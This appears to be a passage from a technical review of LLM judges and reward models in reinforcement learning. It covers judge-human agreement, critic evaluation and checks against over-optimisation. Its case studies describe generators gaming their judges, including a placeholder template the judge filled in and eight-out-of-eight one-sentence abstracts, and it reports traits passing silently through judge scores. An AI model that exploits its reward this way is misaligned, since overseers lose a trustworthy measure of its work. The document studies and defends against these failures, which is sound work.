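$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Their example is the question of whether *n*³ + 3*n*² + 2*n* + 1 can be divisible by 2024. It cannot, because the first three terms sum to *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), which is always even, so the total is odd.

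| Criterion | Weight | Partly correct answer | Fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an explicit final answer | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Notices that the total is odd and 2024 is even | 5 | No | No |
| Factorises the first three terms correctly | 4 | Yes | No |
| Each step follows from the last | 5 | Yes | No |
| Contains no invented or guessed numbers | 3 | Yes | No |
| **Rubric reward** | | 17/22 = 0.77 | 5/22 = 0.23 |
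| **Single grade** | | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The two answers differ by 0.54 under the rubric but by only 0.15 under the single grade. However, the partly correct answer still gets 0.77 under the rubric, though it lacks the one observation that settles the question. Because the rubric score is a weighted sum, an answer can make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting several easier ones.

Training with rubrics worked modestly better than training with single scores. The student, Qwen3-4B, solved 24.2% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition before training, 65.0% after training with rubric rewards, and 62.5% after training with a judge's overall score. On three other competition sets, the rubric's lead was also between two and three percentage points. Ye and colleagues' updated discriminator raised the 24.2% only to 27.5%. Hong and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves,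 and the results may not carry over to open-ended writing because these problems have exact answers.

### How closely judges agree with people

Many recent papers check a judge against a sample of human labels before relying on it. The most useful ones also report how well the human labelers agree with each other.

Several such checks cover open-ended text. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how models respond when users disagree with them, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) scores models' attempts at scientific discovery. *Ask or Answer* (2026) rates replies to health misinformation, and *What Users Cannot See* (2026) rates emotional support. The table gives kappa for all of them except *Ask or Answer*, for which it gives Scott's pi, a similar measure.

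| Study | What the judge rated | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | What became of the disputed claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response breaks a given rule | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Memorisation | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Same study | Validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
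| Same study | Structure | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |
| *Ask or Answer* | Overall quality | 0.55 | 0.63–0.78 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | How far a reply soothes, reframes or endorses | 0.63–0.72 | 0.40–0.80 |
| Same study | How far it endorses, taken alone | 0.63–0.65 | 0.40 |

In most rows, the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. *Ask or Answer* is an exception, because its human raters agreed with each other more than with the judge in every comparison. The paper somewhat overstates its result when it calls the judge a reliable proxy for human evaluation.

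The last row might suggest that judges outperform experts, but *What Users Cannot See* warns against that reading. Its judges' scores were compared with the average of two experts, and an average is steadier than either expert alone. If two experts' ratings have a correlation of ρ, a third rater who was exactly as good would have a correlation with their average of

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

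For ρ = 0.40, that is 0.48. The weighted kappa in this study behaves much like a correlation, so averaging accounts for part of the judges' advantage. The experts' figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

Even without averaging ratings, a judge can also agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two graduate students rated 100 responses on a five-point scale. GPT-4.1 gave the same rating as one student on 80% of the responses and as the other on 62%, while the students matched each other on 56%. One explanation is that GPT-4.1's ratings often fell between theirs.

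Human annotators sometimes agree so closely that differences between them could explain very little of a judge's disagreement with the group. Nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967.

All these figures describe text from models that had not been trained against the judge, so they are weak evidence about what a generator writes after thousands of training updates against it.

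### A placeholder that the judge completed

Salimi and colleagues trained a generator to propose research ideas and saw how far a judge's scores can depart from quality. The generator received a question from a published paper. The judge received the question, the proposed idea and the paper's abstract, and awarded 1 if the idea matched the method in the abstract. They trained the generator without a KL penalty.

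The average reward stayed near zero until about epoch 6 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11. The generator had stopped proposing ideas and was submitting a template with "... your answer here ..." where the idea belonged. The judge, which had the abstract in its prompt, filled in the missing idea as it wrote out its reasoning, then compared that idea with the abstract and found a match.

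Salimi and colleagues discovered the problem by reading samples that had earned a reward of 1. They fixed it by changing the judge, but don't say which change worked. In the final version, two "Analysts" break the idea and the abstract into methodological parts and debate whether they match. An "Evaluator" then reads the debate and gives the verdict.

On the 177 labelled examples, some of which came from exploited training runs, this judge had a precision of 1.00 and a true-acceptance rate of 30%, compared with 0.85 and 49% for a single call to the model. Salimi and colleagues accept the lower acceptance rate because rewarding bad ideas encourages exploitation, whereas rejecting good ones mostly slows learning. That reasoning is sound if the rejections are fairly random. If the judge consistently rejects one kind of good idea, the generator will learn to avoid it.

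The perfect precision is uncertain because it rests on few acceptances. The published rates imply that about 55 of the examples were valid and that the final judge accepted about 17. With no errors among 17 acceptances, the true share of bad ideas among those accepted could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Salimi and colleagues also used the same examples to choose among their designs, which tends to inflate the measured precision. Judges with two, four and six Analysts all reached 1.00 while one with three reached 0.96, which suggests that chance played a part. The paper's description of the judge as a "foolproof gatekeeper" therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

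Human ratings are better evidence of whether training helped. Experts scored ideas for 30 open research questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written each idea.

| Generator | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Trained to imitate published ideas | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| Trained on the judge's rewards | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

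Training on the judge's rewards seems to have made the ideas more novel and effective but slightly less feasible. However, the comparison was unequal, because the judge-trained generator wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel, while the untrained model's ideas were not selected this way. The paper also gives no measure of spread for these averages, so the 0.16-point fall in feasibility could be chance. The gains in novelty and effectiveness are larger, and suggest that a judge can improve a generator by human standards once someone has found and closed an obvious loophole.

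### Eight out of eight for one sentence

The generator in *ACTG-ARL* exploited its judge, Gemini, even though the judge made no obvious mistake. Hu and colleagues wanted synthetic biomedical abstracts that could stand in for private documents. Their generator received eight required attributes, such as neuroscience as the field and fruit flies as the organism, and wrote an abstract to match. Gemini then read the abstract and filled in the same eight attributes. The reward was the share of attributes that matched.

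During reinforcement learning, the generator began writing one-sentence summaries instead of abstracts, which average about 300 tokens in the real data. One sentence, about whether "larval synaptic plasticity is preserved" in fruit flies, scored 8 out of 8. "Synaptic plasticity" matched both the field and the cellular scale of the research, and "experimentally evaluated" matched the laboratory method. The sentence mentioned no specific disease, as required. It also gave no sample size, but the judge inferred from the fruit flies that the study relied on animal replicates.

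Most of these verdicts are defensible individually, but the rubric is flawed because it has no item for whether the text is a complete abstract.

Hu and colleagues noticed the problem because they also tracked MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles real ones. MAUVE fell sharply as the reward rose, and reading the outputs showed why. Their repair left the judge and the rubric alone and changed the generator's training loss to

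$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\gamma L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first term is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. The second trains the generator to imitate good examples, which Hu and colleagues produced by applying best-of-n to the generator as it was before reinforcement learning. The weight γ starts high, which keeps the output close to real abstracts, and gradually falls.

The repaired generator matched the required attributes about as well as the one that exploited the critic, and its MAUVE score stayed high. This is good evidence that imitation can make a generator meet a requirement the rubric omits, at least when the starting model already meets it. Hu and colleagues did not report human ratings of the texts, and MAUVE compares whole collections of texts, so it could miss faults in individual abstracts.

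### Traits that pass through scores

A judge may also pass on preferences unrelated to the task. Earlier research found that a model can acquire another model's traits by imitating its text, even when the text shows no apparent sign of them. This effect is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores alone can transmit traits.

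The student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented syllables or of numbers. The judge was the student's starting model, either fine-tuned to prefer one animal or given an instruction such as "You love elephants." It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list. Students trained for 80 steps with a KL penalty, and any list that broke the format rules, for instance by containing the animal's name, got the lowest score in its group of eight.

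Each student had a twin with the same starting weights and prompts, whose judge preferred a different animal. Let *B* be the log-probability that a student gives to "elephant" minus the one it gives to "tiger", averaged over 40 preference items. The transfer is half the difference between the changes in the two twins:

$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}}-\Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\right)$$

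The comparison cancels changes that would have happened with either judge. Those changes varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect of the animal.

Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of student, judge type, list type and animal pair, and excluded two because the student wrote too few valid lists. Transfer was statistically significant in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, always toward the judge's animal. On a looser test, 22 showed transfer toward that animal and two showed transfer away from it. About two in each direction would be expected by chance.

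The effects were small. In the combinations with clear transfer, *S* ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08, so the relative likelihood of the two animal names differed between the twins by about 2% to 18%. The students' written answers changed in only two of the 12 combinations tested this way, and neither result remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

A single training step changes *B* by approximately

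$$\Delta B\approx\eta\sum_i A_i k_i$$

Here η is the learning rate, *A_i* is the score of list *i* relative to its group, and *k_i* measures how much making that list more likely also raises *B*. A judge prompted to love elephants gives slightly higher scores to lists whose syllables share letters with "elephant". If those lists also tend to have a positive *k*, each update makes the student slightly more likely to name elephants. With number lists, the animal in the judge's prompt shifted the judge's scores in favor of larger or smaller numbers. The lists therefore carry a signal, but a reader would have no reason to connect it with an animal.

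One control shows that the judges' preferences caused the transfer. Kim and Choi scored every list with both twins' judges and split the scores into a shared part *c* and a part *s* that differed between the judges. They then trained on

$$r=c+\alpha s$$

Setting α = 1 gives the original reward, and α = 0 gives both twins the same reward. In the two combinations tested, removing the difference between the twins' rewards lowered *S* by 0.107 and 0.084 and eliminated the transfer, although the students changed just as much overall. Each test used only eight pairs of students, and the *p*-values were 0.023 and 0.031. In another control, replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference, so the order within the lists is enough to transfer the trait.

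Transfer seems to depend on how closely the judge and student are related. Kim and Choi found no clear transfer in any of the 46 combinations where the judge and student came from different model families, or in 16 tests with larger judges of 8 billion parameters. Using an unrelated model as the judge may therefore offer some protection, though the tests could have missed a small effect.

Further experiments used judges that valued being rude, harsh or persuasive, with 40 pairs of students for each of 12 combinations. Six combinations showed significant transfer at the end of training, four toward the judge's trait and two away from it. The choices implied by the students' answer probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point.

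These results do not show that ordinary judges pass on traits in the same way. A yes-or-no verdict only divides eight texts into two groups, which leaves less room for a hidden preference than ranking them by log-probability. Log-probability is also a poor measure of quality for some tasks. When Hong and colleagues used it to separate correct from incorrect mathematics solutions, its AUROC was 0.35, worse than chance, compared with 0.90 for rubric rewards.

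### Whether a stronger judge prevents exploitation

A stronger judge should make fewer mistakes caused by careless reading. Salimi and colleagues found that a single-call judge favoured long answers and superficial overlap in wording, and that their debating judge made fewer false acceptances. In the medical experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a panel of stronger models detected a loss of quality that the judge's scores did not show.

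But the placeholder worked because the judge could write a research idea itself. A classifier that returns only a number could not have supplied the missing text. A more capable judge might supply it more convincingly. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that generators exploited verifiers that write out their reasoning but not one that gives a verdict directly. A more direct remedy is to check that a draft contains an answer before comparing it with anything. Hiding the reference answer from the judge, as Hong and colleagues do, should also help, although a criterion can reveal the answer too. For example, their criterion about odd and even numbers gives away the key step of the proof.

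A more accurate judge would not have prevented the one-sentence abstracts either, because even a perfect judge would have to give full marks to a sentence that met all eight requirements. To prevent them, the developer has to add the missing requirement or keep the generator close to examples that already satisfy it.

None of these experiments trained the same generator against a weaker and a stronger judge with the same criteria and then had people rate the results, so it is unknown how much a stronger judge helps. The two documented cases suggest that a stronger judge changes how generators exploit it more than it prevents exploitation. Long answers and borrowed keywords should raise scores less, so a generator is more likely to score well by producing texts that meet the written criteria without doing the task.

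## Testing a critic before and during training

Training a generator takes far more computation than scoring a set of labelled texts, so developers usually choose a critic by its accuracy on such a set. Several experiments have found that this accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well, but those of reinforcement learning much less reliably.

### Accuracy and the trained generator

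Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten critics on copies of one preference dataset, with a different share of the labels reversed in each copy. Each critic then served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised one generator against the imperfect critic (π_c) and another directly against the gold model (π_g). If *J* is the mean gold score and π₀ the starting model, the measure of success is

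$$\frac{J(\pi_c)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_g)-J(\pi_0)}$$

A value of 0.6 means that training on the critic produced 60% of the improvement that training on the gold model produced. The rank correlation between accuracy and this value was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but critics with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. Expected calibration error was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. Because the label errors were random, these critics probably had few of the consistent errors that generators exploit most easily. Accuracy may be a weaker predictor when critics have such errors.

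*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones. Across 113 critics, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on standard tests. Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the critics for reinforcement learning. The weakest critics produced weaker generators, but critics that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results.

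The exceptions were critics that started from a different fine-tuned model than the generator did. With these critics, results dropped sharply, even when the critic had a top benchmark score and even though both models came from the same base model. Malik and colleagues report the best saved version from each run, so their results show little about how far quality falls if training continues.

Other benchmarks predict the results of training no better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its ranking of critics and the results of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that the correlation for the original RewardBench had become negative among the best critics.

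### Why an accurate critic can be a poor teacher

A critic's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, whereas the policy gradient depends on the differences between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore studied reward variance, the variance of a critic's scores over the texts a generator writes for one prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise true quality by a given amount is at least proportional to *V*^(−1/3), where *V* is the average reward variance at the start of training. If *V* is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the critic is.

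The test used a generator with 2.8 billion parameters and a strong reward model as the gold model. Five critics were trained on different mixtures of the generator's outputs and other models' outputs. A sixth ranked every text as the gold model did, but its scores fell in a narrower range. The table shows four of the six critics.

| Critic | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
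|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the generator's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on them | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate critic improved the generator much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures illustrate the theory but are not reliable estimates, because they come from only six critics, one of them built to demonstrate it. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement.

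The earlier formula for how fast true quality *q* rises as the KL penalty weakens suggests why the combination works:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)=\rho\,\sigma_q\,\sigma_r$$

A critic's scores therefore need to correlate with quality (ρ) and have enough spread (σ_r). Spread can be compared between critics only if their scores are on the same scale, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by 100. Spread can also come from noise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that critics often give different scores to equally good answers, which increases the spread but lowers the correlation. In a second experiment by Razin and colleagues, the critic with the largest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in quality, because it was inaccurate.

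Early gains also don't guarantee good results later in training. Some of the imperfect critics provided better rewards than the gold model at first, but with longer training, quality levelled off sooner and could fall.

Two studies disagree about whether a critic should be tested on the generator's own outputs. Razin and colleagues found that critics that were accurate only on other models' outputs worked poorly for training the generator. Wen and colleagues found that testing on the generator's own outputs did not consistently improve predictions of how training would turn out. The results may differ because the studies made their critics differently. Wen and colleagues reversed random labels, which should make a critic worse on every kind of text, so any test set should reveal the damage. Razin and colleagues trained critics on different kinds of text. This makes each critic reliable on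 different texts, so the test has to include texts that the generator writes. Critics in practice are more like those of Razin and colleagues, which favours including the generator's own outputs.

### Measuring over-optimisation directly

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compare a critic's scores with true quality as best-of-n selection gets stronger. They fit Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to both, with *f* for true quality and *g* for the critic score, and define the degree of over-optimisation as the area between the curves divided by the area under *f*:

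$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^{k}|f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^{k}f(x)\,dx}$$

Here *x* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *k* is the end of the measured range. A γ of zero means the two curves coincide. For 14 critics of mathematics solutions, γ explained more than 70% of the variation in results after reinforcement learning. It also closely tracked best-of-64 results, but this is weaker evidence because γ is calculated from best-of-n results on some of the same problems.

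Measuring γ requires more than 500,000 scores for each critic, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that predicts it. They tried 16 designs, including these five:

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 model without preference training | 3% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 21% |
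| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 92% |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 94% |

The top row shows the design of the original RewardBench. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a critic could score well by preferring short answers. *AceMath* (2024) shows how much this can inflate scores. Several critics that were over 95% accurate on RewardBench's mathematics problems reached only 20% to 37% on RewardMATH, although part of the drop is because RewardMATH has more wrong answers per problem.

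Kim and colleagues warn against choosing the test that correlates most strongly with γ. One test design explained close to 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in results after reinforcement learning. Another design explained over 83% of the variation in those results.

### Tests before training

Besides comparing critics on a benchmark, a developer can test how a particular critic fails by changing a text in ways that don't change the correct verdict. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks, to test ten leading critics, seven of them classifiers. In the original mathematics problems, every correct answer had its result in a box and every incorrect one had it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one critic's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The most accurate classifier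 lost its lead under each of 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues then trained a critic to give paraphrases similar scores. For a text *y* with human score *h* and an automatic paraphrase *ỹ*, the loss is

$$L=\big(r(x,y)-h\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

On ordinary chat, this raised accuracy on altered texts from 78.3% to 82.6% and lowered it on unaltered ones from 93.6% to 90.5%. The critic also became more robust to changes other than paraphrase. Texts selected with this critic won up to 59% of comparisons judged by a language model, but Wu and colleagues did not try the critic in reinforcement learning.

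Average accuracy on reworded texts understates the danger, because a generator can succeed with only one wording that passes. If each rewording of a bad text has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of 20 will pass with 88% probability. A useful test therefore counts the bad texts for which any rewording passes. The rewordings have to suit the critic. For a neutrality critic, changes to spacing and spelling are safer than paraphrases, which can change a sentence's tone.

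Minimal pairs test whether a critic notices a single detail that changes the correct verdict. One text might say "except on Mondays" and the other "on Mondays", and the critic passes only if it judges both correctly. A critic that relies on word overlap will fail. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether critics detect subtle differences of this kind and whether they resist being swayed by style. Critics that did better on it also gave better best-of-n results in mathematics and code.

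Some failures need texts that no ordinary test set contains:

| Text to submit | What a high score would reveal |
|---|---|
| An empty text, a single word or an unfilled template | The reward does not require the generator to do the task |
| A copy of the source, exact or with one word changed | The reward does not require new wording |
| A good text cut to a tenth of its length | Leaving out content costs little |
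| A good text with its last sentence repeated ten times | The critic favours length or ignores repetition |
| A good text paired with the wrong source | The critic judges the text without the source |

When a high score is correct, as it is for a copy, the remedy is to add a requirement to the reward rather than retrain the critic. Testing very short texts would probably have exposed the flaw in Pang and colleagues' faithfulness reward before training began. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) provides some evidence from mathematics for the last row. It altered the critics' inputs and concluded that they rely more on the reasoning steps than on the problem, although shuffling the questions still made selection much worse.

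Finally, testers should measure accuracy separately by subject, length, dialect and the model that wrote the text. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025), one critic made errors on fewer than 3.5% of comparisons between solutions from Llama 3 models but did worse on those from Mistral-7B. An average can hide a much larger gap. A critic that is 97% accurate on nine-tenths of the texts and 60% accurate on the rest is 93% accurate overall. Each group also needs enough examples, because 18 correct verdicts out of 30 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 42% to 75%.

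### Checks during training

Even a critic that passes every test may fail on texts that the generator has not yet learned to write. The most direct check is to have people rate texts from successive saved versions (checkpoints) of the generator. All versions should answer the same prompts, which the generator never trains on. Raters should see the texts in random order, without the critic's scores or any sign of which version wrote them. Including texts from the starting model in every round helps to distinguish changes in the generator from changes in the raters' standards.

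Small samples can miss a serious decline. If the share of acceptable texts falls from 90% to 85%, a comparison of 100 texts from each version has a standard error of 4.7 points, about as large as the fall. Detecting a fall of this size with 80% probability takes about 680 texts from each version, or fewer if using the same prompts for both versions makes the results more consistent.

Some of the rated texts should come from the generator's highest-scoring outputs, because training makes those more likely. Suppose 10 of 10,000 drafts have a flaw that leads the critic to overrate them. A random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one. If all ten are among the 100 top-scoring drafts, reading those 100 will find every one. Salimi and colleagues found the placeholder that their judge had been completing by reading top-scoring outputs. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions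 of the critic's and the gold model's scores every 300 steps, on 2,000 unseen instructions, because comparing means misses differences among the highest rewards, which affect training most. A developer also needs a random sample, because the top-scoring texts can't be used to estimate how common a failure is overall.

A second, held-out critic can score far more texts than people can. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the training critic's score and the held-out critic's score as a measure of over-optimisation. The developer should put both scores on the same scale at the start, then watch for the training critic's score rising while the other stalls or falls. The held-out critic must not supply rewards. Using it repeatedly to choose settings or checkpoints also weakens it as a test, because the chosen versions will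 tend to be ones it overrates.

A second critic is useful mainly if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two critics each accept 20% of bad texts and their errors are independent, only 4% of bad texts pass both. If they have learned the same error, 20% pass both and the second critic adds nothing. Critics trained on the same labels often share errors, as those in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did with lists. Using new annotators, new source texts or a different method, such as an entailment test alongside a paraphrase classifier, protects better against shared errors than changing the random seed.

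Cases where critics disagree are therefore more informative than cases where they agree, and more useful for people to judge. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selects the pairs of answers on which two critics disagree most. Asking people to judge those pairs shows which critic is wrong.

Simple counts cost almost nothing and can run on every batch:

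- **Length:** the average, and the shares of very short and very long texts.
- **Repetition:** the share of three-word sequences that have already appeared in the same text.
- **Copying:** the share of the output's word sequences that also appear in the source.
- **Vocabulary:** the words and phrases whose frequency has risen most since the start.

The vocabulary count is the broadest check because it doesn't require guessing the exploit in advance. It would have flagged "conduct" in Pang and colleagues' translations and the goblins in OpenAI's models. It should also catch the apologies in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), where a critic had learned to give high scores to answers containing them. The generator's internal activations may be another signal. In the same paper, they looked clearly different for eight exploitative answers and eight normal ones, but 16 answers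 are too few to show that a detector would work. An unusual count is a reason to read the texts but doesn't prove exploitation, since a summariser that starts out too wordy should learn to write less.

### What 300 clean samples show

Suppose people read 300 randomly chosen texts and find none that are bad. If the true failure rate is *f*, the probability of this result is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%. For *n* samples,

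$$(1-f)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For *n* = 300 with no bad texts, the bound is about 1%. One bad text among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%, and three to about 2.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples with no bad texts. A bound of 1% still allows up to 10,000 bad texts in a million.

The calculation assumes that the readers recognise every bad text and that the prompts resemble those the generator will receive in use. If the readers miss 30% of bad texts, the bound becomes 1.4%.

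The bound applies only to the process that produced the samples. If 1% of single drafts are bad, a set of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad draft. A developer who reads single drafts but deploys best-of-100 could therefore see the failure rate rise from 1% to 63% if the critic prefers the bad drafts.

An upper bound on a generator's flaw rate, estimated from a sample of its drafts, is no longer valid after further training. A generator that produces a flaw in one draft in 1,000 has a 74% chance of producing 300 drafts without it. If the critic overrates that flaw, further optimisation can spread it to most of the output, so each new version needs its own sample. To be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below 1% at all of 20 checkpoints, the developer needs about 600 drafts from each, all without the flaw.
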